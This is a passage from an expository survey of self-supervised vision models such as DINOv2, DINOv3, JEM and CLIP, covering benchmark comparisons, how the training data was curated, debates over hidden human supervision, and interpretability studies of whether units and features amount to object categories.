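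*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) increased the network to 6.7 billion weights and the main training set to 1.7 billion pictures, and reached about 88%. Also in 2025, Web-SSL applied DINOv2's training method to a 7-billion-weight network and billions of web pictures, and V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video. V-JEPA 2 did best at recognizing movement. It scored 77.3% on Something-Something v2, which tests whether a program can tell apart actions such as putting something down and pretending to put it down.

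In October 2026 Seitzer and colleagues ran the same tests on several of these networks and on JEM, their patch-by-patch method. They replaced the linear probe with an attention probe, a small classifier that also learns which patches to rely on. Its scores are about a point higher, so they shouldn't be compared directly with the older linear-probe scores. The segmentation test, ADE20k, requires the network to assign a category to every pixel of a scene. For each category, the area where the predicted and true regions overlap is divided by the area they cover together, and the score is the average over categories, as a percentage.

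| Frozen label-free features | Training pictures | Weights | ImageNet, attention probe | ADE20k segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 1.1 billion | 87.3% | 49.5 |
| Web-SSL | billions | 7 billion | 87.5% | 42.2 |
| DINOv3 | 1.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 89.0% | 55.9 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, successor to V-JEPA 2 | 163 million pictures and videos | over 1 billion | 83.2% | 47.8 |
| JEM | 140 million | 7 billion | 86.9% | 54.4 |

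DINOv3 leads on both tests, but JEM comes close with a twelfth as many training pictures. JEM also beats DINOv3 on panoptic segmentation, which also requires telling apart individual objects of the same category. It scores 23.9 against 21.6 on ADE20k, and 27.3 against 27.0 on another data set. Model size alone explains little of the progress. When Seitzer and colleagues retrained DINOv2's method on 140 million pictures, going from 1 billion weights to 7 billion raised ImageNet accuracy only from 86.9% to 87.7%. Web-SSL had as many weights as DINOv3 but did worse at segmentation than the much smaller DINOv2.

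Part of DINOv3's lead in segmentation comes from the extra loss term that keeps its patch features precise about location. Late in training, this term pulls the similarities between patches back towards those in an earlier copy of the network. When Siméoni and colleagues tested it, ADE20k segmentation rose from 50.3 to 55.7, while linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 88.2% to 88.0%. Without the term, segmentation got worse during training even as ImageNet accuracy kept rising. Researchers had for years judged label-free methods mainly by ImageNet accuracy, which alone would have hidden the problem.

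Features learned without labels have also overtaken those learned with labels in object detection. Siméoni and colleagues froze DINOv3, trained a detector on top of it, and reached a mean average precision of 66.1 on COCO, a larger and harder benchmark than PASCAL VOC. They report that this beats specialized systems with fully fine-tuned networks. On ImageNet, they say, label-free training has reached the level where training with labels or captions had already plateaued. In 2023, DINOv2 was still behind, with 88.9% even after fine-tuning with labels, compared with a record of 91.1%.

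### Against captions

By then the main alternative to learning without labels was learning from captions rather than category labels. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, trained on 400 million web pictures and the text that accompanied them. It uses a contrastive objective like SimCLR's, but pairs each picture with its caption instead of an altered copy. One network encodes pictures and another encodes text, and training gives a picture and its own caption similar codes. People had already written the captions for their own purposes, so this supervision costs far less than ImageNet's labels.

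CLIP's best version scored 85.3% on the ImageNet linear probe. OpenCLIP, an open imitation trained on 2 billion captioned pictures, scored 86.2%, and DINOv2 scored 86.5%. Oquab and colleagues also compared OpenCLIP and DINOv2 on many other tests, where the differences were much larger.

| Frozen features, 2023 | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Plant and animal species (iNaturalist 2021) | 85.7% | 76.0% |
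| Photographs chosen because they fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 75.9% | 63.8% |
| Finding other pictures of a landmark (Oxford, hard version) | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Types of place (Places205) | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 78.8% | 87.8% |
| Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 62.5% | 66.4% |

OpenCLIP also scored highest at identifying car models. A plausible reason is that captions connect pictures that look nothing alike. Someone who posts a cartoon of a dog is likely to write "dog" under it, which pulls the cartoon's code towards those of dog photographs. Label-free training has no such link, because crops of a cartoon rarely look like crops of a photograph. Captions probably help less with beetle species or the carving on a particular church door, because few people name or describe these when they post a picture.

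The same reasoning suggests that captions should be weakest where the answer depends on exact positions. A typical caption might mention a cat and a sofa, but not where the cat's left ear ends or how far away the sofa is. Siméoni and colleagues tested this against SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, two strong successors to CLIP from 2025, using frozen features from each patch with at most a linear layer on top.

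| Patch features, 2025 | DINOv3 | Web-SSL | SigLIP 2 | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmenting varied scenes (ADE20k) | 55.9 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 38.9 |
| Segmenting street scenes (Cityscapes) | 81.1 | 68.3 | 64.8 | 61.1 |
| Depth error indoors, in metres (NYUv2, lower is better) | 0.309 | 0.466 | 0.494 | 0.590 |
| Matching points on one object from two viewpoints | 64.4% | 55.0% | 49.4% | 39.9% |
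| Matching parts of different objects of one kind | 58.7% | 32.2% | 42.6% | 23.1% |

DINOv3 has a very large lead on all five tests, and more data doesn't explain it. SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder trained on more than 40 billion pairs of pictures and text. DINOv3's main run used a million batches of 4,096 pictures, or about 4 billion counting repeats, although it cropped each picture ten ways. The Web-SSL column shows that leaving out captions is not enough, since its features tie with SigLIP 2's at segmenting varied scenes and do clearly worse at matching parts of different objects. The advantage belongs to a method that also trains individual patches, uses selected pictures, and takes steps to keep the patches distinct.

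Siméoni and colleagues claim only that DINOv3 is comparable to CLIP's successors at recognizing whole pictures. Label-free features had lagged behind CLIP's at answering questions about pictures, and Web-SSL's designers wanted to find out whether captions or data explained the gap. They trained both kinds of network on the same web pictures and found that label-free training improved faster with size and reached CLIP's level. The label-free network received no text, but its pictures came from MetaCLIP, whose makers had selected them by matching their captions against a long list of words.

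Captioned training still has the practical advantage of connecting visual features to words. To tell cats from dogs with CLIP, a user types "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and checks which text's code is closer to the picture's. This takes no labelled pictures. DINOv3's features have no connection to words, so Siméoni and colleagues added one by freezing the picture network, putting two more layers on top, and training these and a text network on captioned pictures. A system that has to name things on request can therefore learn its visual features without captions, but it still needs people to supply the words that go with them.

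When a task doesn't involve text, label-free training can also use less electricity. Oquab and colleagues estimated that retraining DINOv2 would take 9.7 megawatt-hours, compared with 118.9 for the largest OpenCLIP model. They acknowledged that the comparison is unfair because OpenCLIP's figure includes training a text network.

### How DINOv2's pictures were chosen

DINOv2's 142 million pictures had no labels, but Oquab and colleagues selected them using collections that people had already curated. These included ImageNet, a set of landmark photographs and several data sets of closely related categories. A network trained without labels on ImageNet turned each picture in these collections, and each of 1.2 billion pictures crawled from web pages, into a code. For each picture in the larger collections, a program usually retrieved the four web pictures with the nearest codes. For the smaller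 collections, it sampled web pictures from the same clusters of codes. The program also removed near-duplicates, including near-duplicates of pictures in the benchmarks' test sets.

The selection process took less than two days on 160 graphics processors and used no captions or category names. Yet it selected web pictures because they resembled ones that people had chosen. To measure the effect of this selection, Oquab and colleagues trained the same network for the same number of steps on the selected pictures, on 142 million pictures drawn at random from the same crawl, and on the 14 million pictures in the full ImageNet.

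| Training pictures | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Species (iNaturalist 2018) | Landmarks (Oxford, medium) | Types of place (Places205) | Segmentation (ADE20k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ImageNet | 85.9% | 73.5% | 81.1% | 62.5% | 67.0% | 46.6 |
| Random web pictures | 83.3% | 59.4% | 68.0% | 54.3% | 67.2% | 48.5 |
| Selected web pictures | 85.8% | 73.9% | 82.3% | 64.6% | 67.6% | 47.7 |

Selection helped a lot with species, landmarks and the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A, and it added 2.5 points on ImageNet itself. It hardly mattered for types of place, and for segmentation the random pictures were the best of the three. This may be because selection helps most with things that are common in the curated collections but not on the web. ImageNet has thousands of categories of plants and animals, whereas ordinary street and indoor scenes are common in any crawl.

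DINOv3 was trained on pictures from three sources. Siméoni and colleagues sorted about 17 billion public Instagram pictures into a hierarchy of clusters and sampled evenly across the clusters so that a few popular subjects would not dominate. They added pictures retrieved for their resemblance to chosen data sets, as in DINOv2, and some of those data sets themselves. In shorter test runs, training on raw Instagram pictures gave 84.8% on the ImageNet linear probe, and training on the full mixture gave 87.2%.

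The test runs also measure the effects of balance and resemblance separately. Sampling evenly across clusters raised accuracy on species from 70.1% to 81.3% and the score for finding Paris landmarks from 63.3 to 85.2, but it added only 0.6 points on ImageNet, where retrieving pictures similar to curated ones added 1.9. Balancing doesn't require anyone to choose which subjects matter, so most of the improvement on landmarks and much of that on species didn't come from copying people's choices directly. Those choices still had some indirect influence, because the codes used for clustering came from DINOv2.

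A tenth of DINOv3's million training batches consisted entirely of pictures that people had selected for the 1,000-category version of ImageNet. At 4,096 pictures per batch, that is about 410 million presentations, so the network trained on each of these 1.3 million pictures more than 300 times. It trained on each of the 1.7 billion Instagram pictures about twice at most. DINOv3's score on the ImageNet linear probe is therefore a poor guide to what it would have learned from Instagram alone. The 84.8% in the shorter run is better evidence, and it is still far above the 76.5% that ResNet-50 reached with labels in 2020, though the shorter run's network was also hundreds of times larger.

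### Is the absence of labels the absence of supervision?

Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that learning from pictures without labels is not free of human supervision. A photographer who puts a dog in the middle of the frame has already indicated the picture's subject, and so has whoever selects the picture for a data set. This applies even to an unfiltered crawl. Lao searched Google Images for "tiger" and got tigers in standard poses, centred in the frame. A search for "cup" returned mostly cups with the handle on the right. A network trained on such pictures can pick up these regularities, which come from human habits and not from tigers or cups.

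The learning objective also depends on human judgement, because someone has to choose how to alter the images. Mirroring is harmless for a picture of a cat but can reverse the meaning of a road sign. Giving two crops of the same picture the same code suits most ImageNet pictures, which show one main object, but not pictures of a busy street or a microscope slide.

To support the point about centred objects, Lao plotted the ImageNet accuracy of models in the DINO family against the amount of training data. Accuracy rose as the models trained on more pictures of single, prominent objects, then dropped when the training set grew to include more generic pictures. Lao attributes the drop to the training objective, which still required the same code for different crops even when the crops showed different things.

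The drop agrees with the results for DINOv2's random web pictures, but it has another possible explanation. ImageNet tests the recognition of single, prominent objects, so training on generic pictures would lower the score even if the objective suited them. The random web pictures gave DINOv2 its best score on ADE20k, whose pictures show whole scenes, whereas an objective that failed on generic pictures should have made the features worse at everything. This doesn't rule out Lao's explanation, since DINOv2 also trains on individual patches and may depend less on the crops. But the figure alone doesn't show whether the pictures were a bad match for the objective or for the test.

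The evidence that alterations matter is stronger. Seitzer and colleagues trained a smaller version of JEM without giving each copy of a picture its own random changes, such as shifts in colour. ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.8% to 74.8%, and the ADE20k segmentation score fell from 48.1 to 31.4. DINOv2 and DINOv3 lost much less on these tests when trained on unselected pictures. Yet the alterations draw on little human knowledge beyond the fact that an object stays the same object when the light changes.

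Labels can also influence the choice of method. Oquab and colleagues developed DINOv2 by making ten changes to an earlier method, iBOT, and checking the results on ImageNet's labelled validation pictures. Their main measure was nearest-neighbour accuracy, in which a picture takes the label of the labelled pictures with the most similar codes. It rose from 74.5% to 82.0% over the ten changes. They therefore used labels to choose between versions of the method, though not to train it. They remark that most label-free methods were developed using ImageNet accuracy as a "debugging signal". Lao's proposed checklist for authors includes disclosing whether they tuned a method on the data they use to evaluate it.

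Lao accepts that learning without assumptions is impossible and asks only that researchers state theirs. This answers the objection that Lao's point would make every method supervised, and the distinction useless, because all learning depends on human choices. The distinction also matters in practice. ImageNet needed a separate human judgement for every picture, and its makers took two years to collect them. The decision to vary the colours takes a minute and applies equally to a million pictures or a billion. DINOv2's selection falls in between, since the two-day run added over 100 million pictures but built on the two years of work on ImageNet. Whether human labour limits progress depends mainly on whether it has to grow with the data, and in these systems it mostly doesn't.

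Collecting more pictures without selecting them would not remove human influence, because the collection would still depend on who owns a camera and posts pictures online. Oquab and colleagues tested DINOv2 on photographs of 94 kinds of household and other everyday objects from homes in 54 countries. It was right 89.7% of the time in Europe and 74.0% in Africa. A later version of SEER, trained on unfiltered Instagram pictures, had a slightly wider gap, at 85.6% and 65.9%.

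### Structure that no person supplied

Lao attributes some of the structure in pictures and videos to the physical world rather than to human judgement. For example, nearby things shift more than distant ones when a camera moves, and the parts of a solid object move together. A network that learns from these facts is using assumptions, but they don't come from anyone's taste or categories.

Pathak and colleagues based their 2016 method on the second of these facts. They took about 700,000 videos from the photo-sharing site Flickr and used a program to find groups of pixels that moved differently from the background. Each group gave a rough outline of an object. They then trained AlexNet to draw the outline from a single still frame. Colour alone isn't enough to do this, because a person's face, shirt and trousers look different but move as one. The network had to learn what kinds of thing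 tend to move together. Its outlines matched those drawn by people better than the program's did, with an overlap score of 24.8% compared with 13.1%. The program's mistakes varied from frame to frame, so the network could average them out.

The features improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of frames. Pathak and colleagues had 1.6 million frames and calculated that, if this trend continued, features learned from about 27 million would match those learned with ImageNet's labels. They acknowledged that the number of videos matters too, because frames from the same video are very similar.

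Even these frames were selected to some extent. To remove bad outlines, Pathak and colleagues discarded any frame in which the moving region covered less than 10% or more than 80% of the picture, or took up much of the border. The remaining frames showed objects of a convenient size, away from the edges, much like the centred photographs that Lao describes. But a control experiment suggests that the source of the pictures mattered little at the time. With the convolutional layers frozen, patch prediction scored 33.4% at detection when trained on these frames and 33.2% when trained on ImageNet pictures.

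*Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos*, by Fischer, Sundermeyer and colleagues (2026), extends the use of geometry. Their network learns which way an object is facing, which usually requires people to mark the front and top of many examples. They used about 160,000 videos in which someone films a single object from different sides. Standard software can work out how the camera moved in each video, but only relative to that video, so videos of two different cars give unrelated sets of directions.

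To connect them, the network matches every pixel of an object to a point on the surface of a cube shared by all videos. For each video, the program finds the rotation that best fits the camera's path to the network's current matches. It then uses the rotated path to correct the matches, and repeats both steps. The network gradually matches similar parts of different objects to the same part of the cube. On five benchmarks, the typical error in the predicted orientation was 25.5 degrees, slightly lower than the 26.9 degrees of the best competing method, which was trained with labeled orientations.

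Fischer and colleagues needed more than geometry to get this result. They explain that geometry keeps the views within one video consistent but can't establish that the front of a van corresponds to the front of a sports car. For that, they used features that another network had learned earlier. They also relied on ready-made outlines of each object and on videos that people had filmed while walking around one object at a time. Their result supports the reply to Lao for the shape of an individual object, but much less for what objects of the same kind have in common.

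V-JEPA 2.1, which learned largely from video, shows a similar split. Among the networks that Seitzer and colleagues compared, it had the lowest error in judging indoor depth (0.277 metres, practically tied with DINOv3's 0.278), but it scored nearly six points below DINOv3 on ImageNet. The networks differ in too many ways to attribute the whole split to video, but distance seems easier than categories to learn from motion.

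### Through a child's eyes

Video from a camera on an infant's head is a harder test than any of these because nobody frames the shots, the picture lurches as the child moves, and the same few rooms and toys appear repeatedly. In 2024 Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake of New York University published results from networks trained without labels on 200 hours of such video, recorded from a single child over two years. Averaged over a range of recognition tasks, their best features performed about 70% as well as those of a strong network trained on ImageNet. The features distinguished broad categories and gave some indication of where objects were, but they focused less on objects than ImageNet features did. Video from two other children gave similar results.

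Seventy per cent is far from a replacement, but the amount of data was tiny. A child who is awake for 11 hours a day has about 8,000 waking hours in two years, so the camera captured about 2.5% of what the child saw. The experiment can't show whether the other 97.5% would close the remaining gap, or whether the gap reflects the lack of variety in one child's surroundings. It does show that useful features can emerge from pictures that no photographer composed and no one selected for their subject. There is still some selection, but the learner does it, since an infant chooses where to look and what to pick up.

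## Do the learned features amount to object categories?

A linear probe on DINOv3's frozen features classifies about 88% of ImageNet pictures correctly, but the probe learned its categories from labels, so its accuracy doesn't by itself show how much of each category was already present in the features. Le and colleagues' main evidence that their 2012 network had learned the "concept" of a face was a single unit that responded more strongly to faces than to other pictures.

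When researchers say that a network has learned a category, they may be making any of three claims. The weakest is correlation, which means that a unit's output tends to be higher for pictures of the category than for other pictures. To show this, researchers measure the unit's outputs on labelled pictures and compare them with those of an untrained network. The second claim is readability, which means that a linear probe can identify the category from the features. To show this, they test the probe on new pictures and compare it with a probe on raw pixels or on features from an untrained network. The strongest claim is use, which means that the network's own computation depends on the feature. To show this, they have to change the feature and check whether the output changes as predicted.

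Suppose a network separates photographs of cows, which mostly stand on grass, from photographs of cats, which mostly lie on sofas. One of its units measures how green the picture is. The unit's output is higher for cows, so it correlates with the category. A probe could read the category from this unit alone, sorting most new pictures correctly. But if the network's answer depends only on other units, which respond to horns and hooves, setting the green unit to zero would not change that answer.

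### Neurons for people and places

The idea that a single brain cell might represent one familiar thing dates from the 1960s. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, a review of memory studies, the neuroscientist Lettvin imagined a cell that responds to pictures of a person's grandmother. At about the same time, Konorski proposed that cells high in the visual hierarchy respond to whole categories of objects. Both ideas were hard to test until researchers could record from single cells in epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted in their brains.

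Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues published the best-known of these recordings in 2005. One cell in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, responded to various pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes further cases from the same line of research. One cell responded to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. Another responded to Halle Berry even when she wore a Catwoman mask. Because a spoken name shares no visual features with a photograph, these responses were more abstract than anything a network trained only on pictures could produce.

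However, several of the cells also responded to something else. The Aniston cell responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not to pictures of Aniston next to her former husband, Brad Pitt. The Winfrey cell responded weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. *A theory of the brain* mentions one cell that responded to both the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower, and another that responded to a spider and a snake. Patients can look at only a small number of pictures, so a cell that seems to respond to one thing may respond to many. Stephen Waydo, Quian Quiroga and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a given picture activates about 0.5% of the cells in this region. If a person can recognize 10,000 to 30,000 things, each cell would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them.

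These recordings show a correlation, but not what a patient would fail to recognize without the cell. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, add that cells in the inferotemporal cortex, which feeds into the medial temporal lobe, have graded responses, and that differences between these responses distinguish one picture from another. The brain therefore gives no clear reason to expect one unit per category in an artificial network. In a network, though, researchers can record every unit's response to every picture and switch units off.

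### One butterfly unit, five scores

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured selectivity with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Here μ_max is the unit's average output for the category it responds to most strongly, and μ_rest is its average output for all the others. If a unit averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else, its selectivity is 2/4 = 0.5. A unit that responds only to cats has a selectivity of 1.

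In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared this index with other measures on the same units. They ran the roughly 1.3 million training pictures of the smaller ImageNet through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded more than 5,000 units in its last three hidden layers. One unit seemed to detect monarch butterflies, but how good a detector it appeared to be depended heavily on the measure.

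| Measure for the butterfly unit | Result |
|---|---|
| Selectivity index | 0.92 |
| Share of monarchs among the 60 pictures with the highest output | 98% |
| Share of all monarchs that are among those 60 pictures | 5% |
| Share of monarchs above the best threshold, minus the share of other pictures above it | 0.82 |
| Share of the pictures above that threshold that are not monarchs | about 99% |

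The selectivity index compares only averages. The unit's average output for monarchs was 39.2, so an index of 0.92 implies an average of about 1.6 for everything else. Yet its output was zero for 72 of the 1,241 monarchs. The 98% figure covers only the 60 strongest responses and leaves out the other 1,182 monarchs.

The last figure looks so bad mainly because monarchs are rare, at about one picture in 580. Suppose a unit's output exceeds the threshold for 90% of monarchs and 8% of other pictures, which would also give a difference of 0.82. It would flag about 1,100 monarchs and nearly 58,000 other pictures, so 98% of the flagged pictures would be wrong. But a flagged picture would still be about ten times as likely to show a monarch as a picture chosen at random. Gale and colleagues concluded that networks like AlexNet do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. Their figures support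 this if a detector has to identify a category on its own, but they also show a strong correlation between the unit and the category.

Gale and colleagues also tested generated images, like the blurry face and cat that Le and colleagues had offered as evidence. For each unit, a program produced 100 images that drove its output high, and at least five volunteers judged whether the images had an object in common. At least 80% of the volunteers saw a common object for 59% of AlexNet's output units, which training had assigned to named categories, but for only 4% and 3% of the units in the two hidden layers tested. Even for those few hidden units, the object that people named matched the category of the photograph that activated the unit most only 34% and 23% of the time. A recognizable generated image is therefore weak evidence that a unit's output even correlates with the presence of that object.

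### Categories spread over several units

Single units may be the wrong place to look for object categories. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the outputs of single units with random mixtures, which are randomly weighted sums of all the units in a layer. For each unit and each mixture, in AlexNet and in a network trained on handwritten digits, they displayed the test pictures that gave the highest value. The pictures for a random mixture resembled one another about as much as the pictures for a single unit. One mixture, for example, had its highest values for digits with a round stroke at the top.

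Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning lies in the whole space of features and not in individual units. They compared the pictures by eye rather than with a score, and acknowledged that a unit's top pictures reveal little about how it behaves on the rest. Any weighted sum of good features will be highest for pictures with similar features, so a handful chosen this way from thousands is bound to look alike. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against relying on lists of top pictures than it is for units being arbitrary. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) points out that later work with a numerical score found that single units match meaningful concepts more closely than random mixtures do.

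Still, many units respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives this as a main reason to study combinations of units rather than single units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) likewise treats features as directions in the space of a layer's outputs, so a network could represent more categories than it has units.

Suppose a network has two units and represents a cat as (1, 0), a car as (−0.5, 0.87) and a face as (−0.5, −0.87), three directions 120 degrees apart. The first unit gives the same output for cars and faces, so its output alone doesn't distinguish them. But a later layer can score a picture for "car" by multiplying the two outputs by −0.5 and 0.87 and adding the results. A car scores 1, while a cat or a face scores −0.5, which a rectified unit turns into 0. Cats and faces can be scored the same way, using their own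 pairs of numbers. If a cat and a car appear together, each scores only 0.5, so the arrangement works best when few categories appear at once.

A linear probe could identify all three categories perfectly from such a network, even though no single unit represents only cars or only faces. Le and colleagues searched only individual units, so they could have missed categories that their network represented across many units.

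### What happens without the unit

Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks rely on their selective units by switching off units one at a time, holding each unit's output at zero, and measuring how much worse the network performed. They then calculated the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between each unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for small photographs, it was −0.428, so the less selective units mattered more, although this effect came mostly from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful.

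Their index measures selectivity for single categories, though, and several categories may share a useful feature. A unit that outputs 1 for cars, buses, trucks and bicycles and 0 for six kinds of animal detects wheels perfectly, but its index is only (1 − 0.33)/(1 + 0.33) = 0.5. Morcos and colleagues cautioned that they had not tested selectivity for features of this kind.

Zhou and colleagues found another reason why selective units had seemed unimportant. Using a version of AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of place, they switched off a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall category by 50 points. A 50-point loss in one of 365 categories lowers the overall average by only 0.14 points, so it is barely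 visible in the overall figure.

With 365 categories, the worst-hit one will always look somewhat bad by chance, but chance can't explain why accuracy on fountains and hot springs also fell when the waterfall unit was removed. When Zhou and colleagues removed the ten units that mattered most to a category, its accuracy fell by more than 40% on average, while removing random units made a negligible difference. A unit's selectivity also predicted how much its removal would hurt its worst-hit category. This is good evidence that the network uses these units, and it is compatible with Morcos and colleagues' results, because the two teams measured different kinds of damage.

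Removing a unit from a finished network can't show whether the network needed to develop a selective unit, because the rest of the network learned to work with that unit in place, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) explains. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), by Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, therefore added a penalty for selectivity to the training objective. In one network for small photographs, they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy. When they cut it nearly to zero, accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Networks can thus recognize categories almost as well without category units. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selective units do matter in the first stages of training, so some of the selective units in finished networks may be left over from then.

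All of these networks were trained with labels and produced category names, so researchers could check which names went wrong. A network trained without labels produces no names, so to test whether it uses a feature, researchers have to measure the feature's effect on the training objective or on a later task.

### Objects that nobody had labelled

A network trained with labels can develop features for things its labels don't cover. In 2014 Bolei Zhou and colleagues examined a network trained to recognize 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and kitchens. For each unit, they took the 60 pictures with the highest output and asked people what the active regions had in common. If more than 75% of the pictures showed the same kind of object, they called the unit an object detector. One unit scored 84% for lamps, although nobody had labelled lamps in the training pictures. Lamps are useful for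 recognizing bedrooms, so training the network to recognize bedrooms produced a feature for lamps. Like the 98% for the butterfly unit, this score covers only the strongest responses, so it is evidence of a correlation between the unit's output and lamps.

David Bau and colleagues replaced the human judges with a program in 2017, in a method called network dissection. They used about 60,000 pictures in which people had marked the location of over a thousand concepts, including objects, materials and colours. The program measures how much the region where a unit is active overlaps the region people marked for a concept. It divides this overlap by the total area the two regions cover, and labels the unit a detector for the concept if the result exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low. If the active region and a marked lamp each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough, since 8/192 is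 about 0.042.

Gale and colleagues looked at three units that network dissection had ranked highest for buses in three networks. On average, the units produced somewhat higher outputs for pictures of buses than for other pictures, but none reached the 75% standard of 2014. For one unit, no type of bus appeared at a meaningful rate among the 60 pictures that produced the highest outputs. Network dissection therefore shows where a unit tends to respond, but a high rank does not mean the unit is a good detector.

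*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) extended the method to a network that generates pictures. By changing the outputs of particular units, a person could alter trees and doors in the generated scenes. This supports the view that the network uses those units to produce these objects, even though nobody had labelled trees or doors in the training data.

Early label-free networks did less well under network dissection. In 2017 Bau and colleagues found that networks trained on various self-supervised tasks had many units for textures and relatively few for objects. *Look, Listen and Learn* (2017) reported a better result from a network trained on unlabelled video to judge whether a frame and a sound came from the same video. For 10 of the 34 actions tested, the vision network had units with a strong preference for that action, compared with 1 action for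 the same network with random weights. With a looser definition of a strong preference, the figures were 23 and 4. This evidence is correlational, but the random-weight network is a proper control.

### Outlines in DINO's attention

A vision transformer combines the patches of a picture using attention weights, which determine how much each patch contributes to the code for the whole image. In 2021 Caron and colleagues noticed that the weights in DINO's last layer were concentrated on the main object and often traced its outline, although the network's training had included no outlines.

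To measure this, Caron and colleagues kept the patches that held 60% of the attention weight and compared them with hand-drawn outlines of objects in PASCAL VOC pictures. The overlap score was 45.9% for DINO, 27.3% for the same kind of network trained with labels, and 22.0% for an untrained one. Training with labels barely improved on random weights, probably because a network can often name a dog from its head alone. The attention weights are part of DINO's computation by definition, but the comparison shows only that they correlate with an object's position, not whether they carry any information about its category.

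*DADO* (Gonzalez, Talavera and Radeva, 2025) used the attention maps to draw boxes around objects without any training labels. Attention alone produced a box that matched an object in 61.6% of PASCAL VOC 2007 pictures. Adding depth estimates from a separate program raised this to 78.3%. Finding every object was much harder, with an average precision of 6.2%. The maps were clear when a picture had one central object and noisy in crowded scenes. The system also struggled to separate a horse from its rider when both were at the same depth.

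DINOv2's features are better at recognizing objects, but its attention maps produced correct boxes in only 53.7% of pictures. A model's features can therefore get better for recognizing objects while its attention maps get worse at outlining them.

### Untangling the mixtures

If a network spreads its categories over many units, researchers need a way to separate them. A sparse autoencoder attempts this by applying Olshausen and Field's idea to a network's outputs instead of an image's pixels. It turns a list of unit outputs h into a longer code z, in which most of the numbers are zero, and rebuilds h from the code. A common version minimizes

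‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σ zⱼ, with every zⱼ ≥ 0.

Column j of D is a direction in the space of unit outputs, and zⱼ is the amount of that direction in the current picture. In the two-unit example above, a code of three numbers could have one each for cats, cars and faces. For a picture of a car, only the car number would need to be nonzero. Raising all three numbers equally would not change the rebuilt outputs, because the three directions add up to zero. It would increase the penalty, so training favours the code that uses only the car number.

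In 2025 Mateusz Pach and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the image features of CLIP. Individual numbers in the autoencoders' code responded to more uniform sets of pictures than CLIP's own units did. When the researchers raised individual numbers by hand and passed the altered features to a language model that describes images, its descriptions changed to match. This is evidence that the language model uses these features, but not that CLIP itself does. CLIP also learned from captions, so the categories may have come from words.

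Someone still has to name the numbers in the code. *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a method that uses a language model to do this. Names based on the pictures with the highest values may not fit the weaker responses, as with names for single units. The results also depend on the length of the code and on λ. A longer code may split "dog" into breeds where a shorter one has a single number for all dogs, so the method does not settle which categories are the network's own.

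### Which patches belong to the same object?

A category feature can show that a picture contains dogs without showing which parts belong to which dog. Researchers call the grouping of parts into separate objects binding. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested for binding with a probe that takes the features of two image patches and predicts whether they come from the same object. They trained the probe on pictures with human-drawn outlines and left the vision networks unchanged.

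The probe has to multiply features from the two patches together. Suppose one feature is +1 on the first dog and −1 on the second. The product is +1 if both patches are on the same dog and −1 if they are on different dogs. The sum is 2 or −2 for the same dog and 0 for different dogs, so no single threshold on the sum separates the cases. Li and colleagues' probe combines many such products with learned weights.

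| Network | Training | Accuracy of the same-object probe |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "different" | none | 72.6% |
| Masked autoencoder (MAE) | Filling in missing pixels | 76.3% |
| CLIP | Captions | 82.9% |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet labels | 84.2% |
| DINOv2, large version | Without labels or captions | 90.2% |

This supports readability, and DINOv2's training produced a stronger signal than either labels or captions. MAE has a similar architecture but scored low, which suggests that the training objective matters. In a test image with several red cars, two of them identical, DINOv2's middle layers increasingly separated the individual cars, but its later layers grouped all the red cars together, making the category more prominent than the individual object.

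Li and colleagues also took the part of each patch's features that the probe relied on, shuffled it among the patches of the picture, and retrained a program to outline objects from the altered features. The program's score fell from 44.1 to 39.2 for regions of each category and from 35.1 to 28.2 for individual objects. DINO's own training error rose from 0.618 to 0.675. This last measurement comes closer than the other experiments to testing whether a label-free network uses the information, because it shows the effect on the objective that trained the network. However, shuffling may also have scrambled other information carried by the same features, and Li and colleagues acknowledged that they had not established a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks.

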